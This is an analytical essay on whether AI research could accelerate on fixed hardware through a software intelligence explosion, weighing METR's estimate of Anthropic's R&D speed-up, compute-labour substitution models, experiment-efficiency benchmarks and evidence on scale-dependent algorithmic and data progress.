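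Noah Smith published Naam's essay on his blog. In his introduction, he said he was agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions, and predicted that AI would look "godlike" by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't help settle whether research on fixed hardware would accelerate. Two months later, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) wrote that he had grown sceptical that people concerned with AI safety were having the right debate.

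The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, but he agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. So he and Naam disagree less about today's models than about how quickly their weaknesses will disappear.

Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration. Within weeks, the laboratories' own evidence made that claim harder to defend, at least in the case of one company.

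### What the laboratories have observed

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its models' capabilities were growing at a steady rate despite heavy automation of its work. This could mean that the automated tasks were not the ones holding research back. It could also mean that AI's help was just large enough to offset the growing difficulty of making discoveries, in which case progress would have slowed without that help.

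Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test results, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

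The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its recent progress.

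METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points to these redactions and to the report's timing, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of its models.

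A doubling in speed is still a large effect, and may meet a threshold Anthropic set for itself. The company's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has met this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

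Neither laboratory's experience shows what would happen on fixed hardware, because both kept adding chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. But compute growing at its usual rate could still contribute a great deal. If half of earlier progress came from more compute and half from better software, and compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress doubled, then software progress must have tripled. Researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments and AI agents, and nobody has published how much of the software progress they would have made without the extra chips.

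A faster pace of progress is also weak evidence about *r*. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and a laboratory triples its research effort by adding AI agents. If the agents don't duplicate one another's work, progress immediately becomes three times as fast, then slows as discoveries get harder. If *r* were 2, the first few months could look much the same. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how research effort changed over the period as well as how fast the models improved.

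Common measures of automation don't show that change. According to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR estimates a speedup of about two times. Some of the extra code may have been of little value, or writing code may not have been the main constraint.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz makes a similar extrapolation and points out that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Both describe a company whose chips, revenue and use of AI agents are all rising. On fixed hardware, compounding would require *r* to stay above one without help from those increases. The published estimates are too uncertain to show whether it would.

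Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a laboratory randomly assigns its teams different amounts of research labour and experiment compute and compares their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

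## Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Suppose the data centre with 10,000 chips sets aside 4,000 of them for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 100 chips for a day. The centre can then run 40 experiments a day. With 100 AI researchers, each can run one every two and a half days. If better software raises their number to 10,000, each can run one about every eight months. They can think while they wait, but they may not be able to work out which idea works by thinking alone.

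Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often object that AI research is largely empirical and that experiments need chips. They argue that researchers can make better use of the chips they have, but only up to a point. After that, the growing difficulty of discoveries would slow progress, no matter how many researchers were available.

### A ceiling on the pace

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs that can partly replace each other:

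*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1−α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is the combined research labour of people and AI systems. All three equal one today. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ), so it is below one whenever ρ is negative.

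On fixed hardware *K* stays at one. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and only the compute term remains:

highest possible pace = α^(1/ρ)

With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. If ρ is zero, the formula becomes *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), which has no ceiling.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
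|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute. If α is two thirds, roughly compute's share of research spending, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software explosion could soon fizzle out. Its example was American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the range of economic estimates of ρ at −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

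### Four laboratories and two estimates

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. When chips get cheaper relative to salaries, a company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per researcher. If compute can easily replace labour, the company will shift its spending a lot. If each researcher needs a set amount of compute, the mix will stay the same. In their equation, σ is the elasticity of substitution:

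compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

Their first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, is 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages makes a company use about six times as much compute per researcher. Labour could then replace compute so well that a fixed stock of chips would put no upper limit on the pace of research.

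For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each computing operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace these experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

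In the model, an elasticity below one rules out lasting acceleration unless discoveries get easier as technology advances. An elasticity of exactly one allows it, but only the labour part of research effort grows. If compute makes up two thirds of effort, the returns to software research, *r*, would have to exceed three instead of one for growth to accelerate. Both results assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need.

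The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of near-frontier experiments and could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

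The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The latter is below one and implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace if α is 0.5.

### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Davidson replies that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many trial models of a given ability and run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles the pace whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling rises as the software improves. In the data centre, 10,000 researchers would share 4,000 experiments a day, so each would still get a turn every two and a half days.

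On fixed hardware, the number of experiments per automated researcher holds steady only if the compute needed for an experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run a researcher. A method that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed to train one. Suppose running a researcher takes a tenth as much compute as before and an experiment takes a third as much. If the split of hardware between them stays the same, there will be ten times as many researchers but only three times as many experiments, so each researcher will get 30% as many as before.

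A sceptic can also answer that experiments have to grow with the best models to stay useful. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 percent of the compute in the company's largest training run. Better algorithms would improve both the largest model and the experimental ones, but the company could still run only the same number of experiments on the same hardware.

Davidson has two replies. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that are smaller and smaller relative to the largest training run. Second, over the past decade, the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the world could run fell considerably. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

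The historical reply is strong against the view that near-frontier experiments alone determine the pace of progress. It is weaker against the view that researchers need experiments that keep growing in absolute size, because experiments did grow during that decade and fixed hardware would stop that growth. A company could avoid the problem for a while by holding its models' ability constant and reducing the compute they need, so that each trial used less, but it would have to put off building more capable models in the meantime.

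How much researchers can shrink their experiments probably depends on the method they are testing. One researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) pointed out that some techniques work in large models but fail in small ones. For instance, training on human ratings of model answers may not improve GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3. A laboratory that could train only models the size of GPT-2 might have tried the method and dropped it.

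### Stretching the factory estimates

Davidson also objects to using factory data at all. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. With α at 0.5 in the formula, doubling labour raises the pace by 41 percent if ρ is zero and by 38 percent if ρ is −0.4. No study of factories could reliably distinguish between these values of ρ, but with a million times the labour, research would go 1,000 times as fast if ρ is zero and 5.6 times as fast if ρ is −0.4.

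Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones suggested that firms eventually invent production methods suited to whatever inputs they have in abundance. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems plausible for rewriting code, but finding out whether a new way of doing research works may itself take experiments.

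Davidson uses an extreme example from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to argue that thought can in principle replace experiments completely. An unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment by doing the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson accepts that this isn't practical. On fixed hardware it fails even in principle, because the AI researchers run on the same chips and would need far more operations than the experiment itself.

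His point about intelligence is more persuasive. Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers may also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. In the formula, adding researchers only brings the pace closer to the ceiling, while researchers who learn twice as much from each experiment raise the ceiling as much as doubling the company's experiment compute would.

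AI can also improve in ways that need few large experiments, such as better prompts, better training data and better programs around the model. Davidson argues that limited compute would stop an explosion only if it held back every one of these methods, since researchers will switch to whichever still works. This makes an early halt less likely, though discoveries using the remaining methods will also get harder.

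Finally, Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up today's progress less than tenfold, given that they could design better trials and stop bad ones early. He concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and zero. This is a judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept such a low ceiling.

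Within Davidson's range for ρ, the bottleneck matters most in the later stages. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is zero. With 100,000 times the labour, the pace is 20 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times if ρ is zero. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the limits on experiments.

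### What researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies a similar question. They asked each researcher to imagine that every employee at their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each working 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in research labour. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute.

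| Researcher | How much faster AI progress would be | Speed-up of experiments from running them at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for the next 30 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 3.3 times for the next 5 years' worth | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 times for the next 60 years' worth | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times for the next 3 years' worth, about 3 times for the next 10 | "Massively" faster |
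| 5 | 3 times for the next 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times for the next 10 | 15 to 20 percent |

Forethought summarises the interview answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. With 900 times the labour and α at 0.5, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to a ρ of about −1 and a speed-up of 20 to about −0.07. The answers are therefore consistent with almost the whole range of economic estimates. The fourth researcher expected the gains to fade, while the first and fifth expected them to grow.

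Fixed hardware would probably have lowered the five interviewees' estimates. In the scenario they imagined, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the AI copies ran on additional chips. The interviewers also found the five through professional contacts and thought they best represented researchers who expect fast progress.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares two imaginary companies. The normal one has 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. The slow one has 800 researchers, none better than today's median, and only a week, but it has enough chips to get the same total chip time. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would match the slow one's progress in a tenth of its year or less.

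An automated company also has the same total chip time, but its 200,000 researchers are as good as the world's best and do 50 years of thinking in the year. They argue that if having fewer, slower staff would hurt so much, having more, faster staff should help about as much. They estimate that the automated company would progress at least 10 times as fast as the normal one, and probably about 20 times.

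However, cutting an input can reduce output more than increasing it by the same factor helps. Greenblatt and Lifland themselves mention a wheat field, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the crop but a hundred times the usual amount would hardly improve it. The formula behaves similarly. With ρ at −0.4 and α at 0.5, a hundredth of the labour makes progress 26 times slower, while a hundred times the labour makes it only 3.9 times faster.

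They doubt this explains much, because AI research compute has grown more than 10-million-fold since 2012 with no obvious point at which one input stopped mattering. That is a fair reason to doubt that today's balance is special. But researchers had over a decade to adapt their methods to more compute, and the number of researchers was also rising. The thought experiment mainly helps people check whether their guesses are consistent.

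### Choosing better experiments

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these skills on eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system being tested planned the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 GPU.

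The standard was the best attempt at each problem by 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as that standard (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to taking about 17 hours to reach a result that takes the expert 40. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

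This is the most direct evidence that better thinking can replace some experiments. Doubling this efficiency has the same effect on the formula as doubling experiment compute, so it raises the ceiling. It also shortens the wait for results, which extra researchers working in parallel can't always do.

Claude Opus 5.0 also became more efficient as Jaffe and Sherburn let it think longer. In one version, it had to keep working while experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. That version was 1.38 times as efficient as the model's usual maximum setting and cost 53 percent more. The interval for the efficiency ratio was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may not have been a real gain.

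On fixed hardware, thinking uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. *TasteVal* counts only the compute for experiments and scoring, so the AI researcher can think for as long as the time limit allows without using its compute budget. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while 40 hours on the H100 cost $100 at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, so models' thinking and coding could easily cost more than the experiments. At larger scales, where each experiment uses thousands of chips, it would make more sense to use compute for extra thinking.

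A researcher who can predict a result can skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90 percent of it by October 2030. Even a perfect forecaster couldn't predict the random variation, and one of Forethought's interviewees thought such noise puts an upper limit on how well anyone can choose experiments.

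The problems in *TasteVal* are easier to learn from than most frontier research, because each comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method for four of them, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. The human experts could see their scores, so the comparison is biased against the model, and four problems are too few for a statistically significant result. The quality of the final results, regardless of compute, has also doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

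None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. Still, if later progress depends on new ideas, the recent trend may not last.

AI systems seem weaker at judging which projects deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that research communities later published. The AI agents often found the same problems as the communities but much less often proposed the same concrete approaches. Both tests measure agreement with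 people, so an AI system with better ideas than theirs would also score badly.

Jaffe and Sherburn apply their trend to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. Since December 2025, efficiency with experiments has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 16 percent per point. If AI systems did all the research and this rate also held at the frontier, progress would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30 percent of the budget.

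### A trial inside a laboratory

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence. Whitfill and Wu's company data can't separate the effect of compute from managers' reasons for buying it. They also plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would not systematically give promising projects more chips.

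The teams would need very different amounts of labour. Doubling one group's labour would make its research 41 percent faster if ρ were zero and 38 percent faster if it were −0.4, a difference too small to detect in a trial of a few dozen teams. The factory data have the same problem. With a hundred times the labour, research would be 10 times as fast if ρ were zero and 3.9 times as fast if it were −0.4. AI agents could make such an increase affordable, at least for well-defined research problems.

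A cheaper test would be to take compute away from research teams. Teams with a hundredth of the usual experiment compute would progress 10 times more slowly if ρ were zero and 26 times more slowly if it were −0.4. They would need enough time to develop methods that work with few chips, since a short trial would exaggerate the bottleneck. The laboratory would also have to try the teams' discoveries in a large training run, because a team limited to small models might make rapid progress on methods that stop working at full size.

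## Did past gains in AI software depend on growing hardware?

Researchers infer the quality of AI software because they can't observe it directly. They estimate how much compute went into training each model and how capable the model is, then attribute to software any improvement that the extra compute can't explain. If a 2024 model matches a 2022 model with a quarter of the training compute, software efficiency rose fourfold in two years. But training runs were growing while software improved, and some of the software improvements may have helped only because of that growth.

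Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this method to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They judged each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word in a text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose roughly threefold a year. Extending that rate over nine years gives a 22,000-fold gain. They warned that their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and that newer methods might do little for small models.

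Later estimates vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who co-led the earlier study, lists central values from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with ranges spanning 1.5-fold to 400-fold. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so a few models can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would be a 244-million-fold gain if compounded over a year.

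### Inventions that need large training runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They took a small language model with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and replaced its modern components with alternatives, mostly older ones. Then they measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

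| Part of the model or its training | Modern version | Alternative | Compute saved by the modern version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model rescales its internal signals | Before each step | After each step | 1.87-fold |
| How training adjusts the parameters | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| How the model represents word order | Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
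| The function inside each layer | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| How the size of training steps changes | Cosine schedule | Other schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

These savings don't multiply. When Gundlach and his co-authors reversed four changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, rather than the 3.55 times implied by reversing each change separately. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

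They also tested the LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM processes text in order and keeps a running summary, while the Transformer, which replaced it, compares the words in a passage directly with one another. In small training runs, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Adding published estimates for other improvements, including better data, brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

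Much of the missing gain appeared when they trained each design at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. In every case the loss followed the same kind of curve:

loss = 1.9 + *a* × (training compute)^(−α)

No model can get below a loss of 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The constant *a* differs between designs, and α measures how much a design gains from extra compute. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for an early-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes 18 to 19 percent of the loss above 1.9 with either Transformer, but only 14 percent with an LSTM.

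The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. Within the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extending the curves gives about 77-fold at the compute typical of notable models in 2017. At the 2023 level of about 10^22 operations, even an early Transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage.

The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training text. A 2020 rule from OpenAI implied that a company with 100 times the compute should make its model about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that both should grow tenfold for the same increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the DeepMind rule produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

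The other gains they counted multiply the total by only 2.6, bringing it to about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The two gains that grew with scale account for 88 percent of those doublings. A 2.6-fold gain over 11 years is about 9 percent a year, the same as the lowest of the four measurements that Tadepalli combined.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 estimates extend the curves by a factor of 100,000. If the difference in α were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold instead of 3,360-fold. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The finding that Transformers gain more from scale is more certain, since other researchers had already found this in speech processing.

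A growing company can therefore appear to improve its software without inventing anything. Suppose it trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Tillman uses figures from an earlier version of the experiments to estimate that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if training runs had been held at 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower progress comes from a single invention, the Transformer.

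### Two formulas with the same past

Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas for a model's capability, *C*. In both, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. The usual method of measuring progress assumes that

*C* = *A* × *T*

As an extreme alternative, they suggest that

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two numbers, so better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the compute.

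Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 1 and double every year. After five years the supply of chips stops growing, but researchers keep doubling the quality of their algorithms.

| Year | Algorithms (*A*) | Training compute (*T*) | Capability if *C* = *A* × *T* | Capability if *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
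| 8 | 256 | 32 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 32,768 | 1,024 |

The formulas agree for the first five years, so measurements of capability from those years could not distinguish them. After that, capability never rises again under the capped formula but doubles every year under the other. If *A* had been only 8 when compute stopped at 32, the capped formula would have allowed two more doublings before capability stopped rising.

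If AI models stopped becoming more capable, the technological feedback loop would weaken but might not end. Researchers might still find ways to run the same model with less computation, and so run more copies of it.

The Transformer falls between the two formulas, since it saves some compute even in tiny training runs. If researchers had invented it on 2023-level hardware, they would have got the whole 352-fold gain at once. So new inventions could still bring large gains on fixed hardware, but gains from using old inventions at a larger scale would stop. Those gains supplied most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023.

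A company could delay this problem by giving one training run a larger share of its chips. In 2024, final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute, so OpenAI could have made them about ten times larger, but only by giving up all its experiments.

### Forecasts for slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. They model research on algorithms with the same equation by Jones as before, with experiment compute as the only input. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithm quality is then proportional to that of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's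 growth rate is also proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen a seven-month doubling time to 14 months.

By this analysis, if compute growth slows from about 2028, as it does in OpenAI's own spending projections, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implies. An 80 percent success rate on such tasks would come seven years later than on the trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

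To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that used similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. Horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, with some levelling off among the largest versions. If the levelling off continued, the delay for week-long tasks would rise from two years to seven.

Their forecasting formula gives no growth on fixed hardware. This overstates the effect of fixing hardware, because the research equation behind the formula allows algorithms to keep improving at a falling rate, as they do in a laboratory whose staff stays the same size.

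Whitfill and his co-authors say that their assumption about research rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so their forecast is not independent evidence of a compute bottleneck. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still lowers the growth of horizons by about 45 percent, instead of 50. They don't model AI researchers whose numbers grow as software improves.

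### Better data on the same chips

The usual measurements of software progress also include gains from better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of the recent progress. Qwen3, for example, has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions. Qwen3 also trained on more text, which takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

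Millidge relied mainly on experience and proposed testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran a similar test (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) with public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They used up to 10^19 operations per model and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Switching to the newer data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would, and switching to the newer recipes as much as 3.7 times. Both changes together were equivalent to about 15 times the compute, much less than the 44 times expected if the gains multiplied.

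This is direct evidence that software can improve without larger training runs, at about 1.57-fold a year. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much research produced it. Dividing the growth rate of software by that of staff at leading AI companies gives an *r* of about 0.5, while using the slower growth of research staff across the sector gives about 2.2. Ho's guess of 10-fold a year, which includes gains from growing hardware, gives 2.6 even when divided by the companies' faster staff growth.

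The experiments with public data also leave out much of what companies now do after the main training run. A larger comparison suggests faster progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from such comparisons. However, newer models may learn partly from the output of larger ones, whose training compute the calculation leaves out.

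How long training data can keep improving on fixed hardware depends on where it comes from. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same scrape of the web, and careful selection from a finite stock of text can improve the data only so much. Selection may also help large models less, because strict filtering leaves so little text that they must be trained on it many times.

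Human experts can write new examples without any chips. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of about $1 billion. AI systems can write examples too, but this takes inference compute. A small model can also learn by imitating a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. Imitation therefore reduces the compute needed for existing abilities more easily than it creates new ones.

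AI systems can also build practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a model can improve by attempting them. The attempts use compute, and the training works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. Forethought expects this kind of training to depend on scale as well, though nobody has measured how much.

Automated researchers could probably improve data quickly by training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. Models became more capable over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than larger training runs do. Better data is therefore the most plausible way to keep improving models on fixed hardware, though the total supply of chips was still growing that year.

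### Finding large gains in small trials

Researchers can sometimes learn from small trials which methods will work best at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with three days of final experiments on eight older Nvidia chips. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run thousands of such comparisons.

Small trials can also mislead. OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute was wrong partly because the researchers had based it on small models.

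A company that correctly predicts a method will work still needs the compute to use it. If a new design starts to help only at ten times the size of the largest run its chips can handle, discovering the design early makes no difference until the company has more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues give a better reason for optimism. Researchers may have concentrated on methods for large training runs because their companies kept buying chips. With fixed hardware, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve runs of the same size, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This suggests that software can improve quickly even when the goal is to match a small model, although the researchers doing this could borrow methods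 from laboratories whose hardware was growing.

Forethought points out that larger training runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, so past progress on small runs could understate what researchers would find on today's hardware. Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely after weighing the evidence on scale, but still puts the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in one year at about 15 percent.

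## How far can software improve on an unchanged machine?

Running a modern program on an old computer shows how much better software can do without better chips. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke limited Stockfish 8, a much newer program, to the computation that a 300 MHz desktop computer from 1997 could have done. Hippke estimated its strength at about 3,000 on the Elo rating scale, on which no human has ever reached 2,900. Hippke also estimated that a 100 MHz desktop from 1994 would have been enough to match Kasparov.

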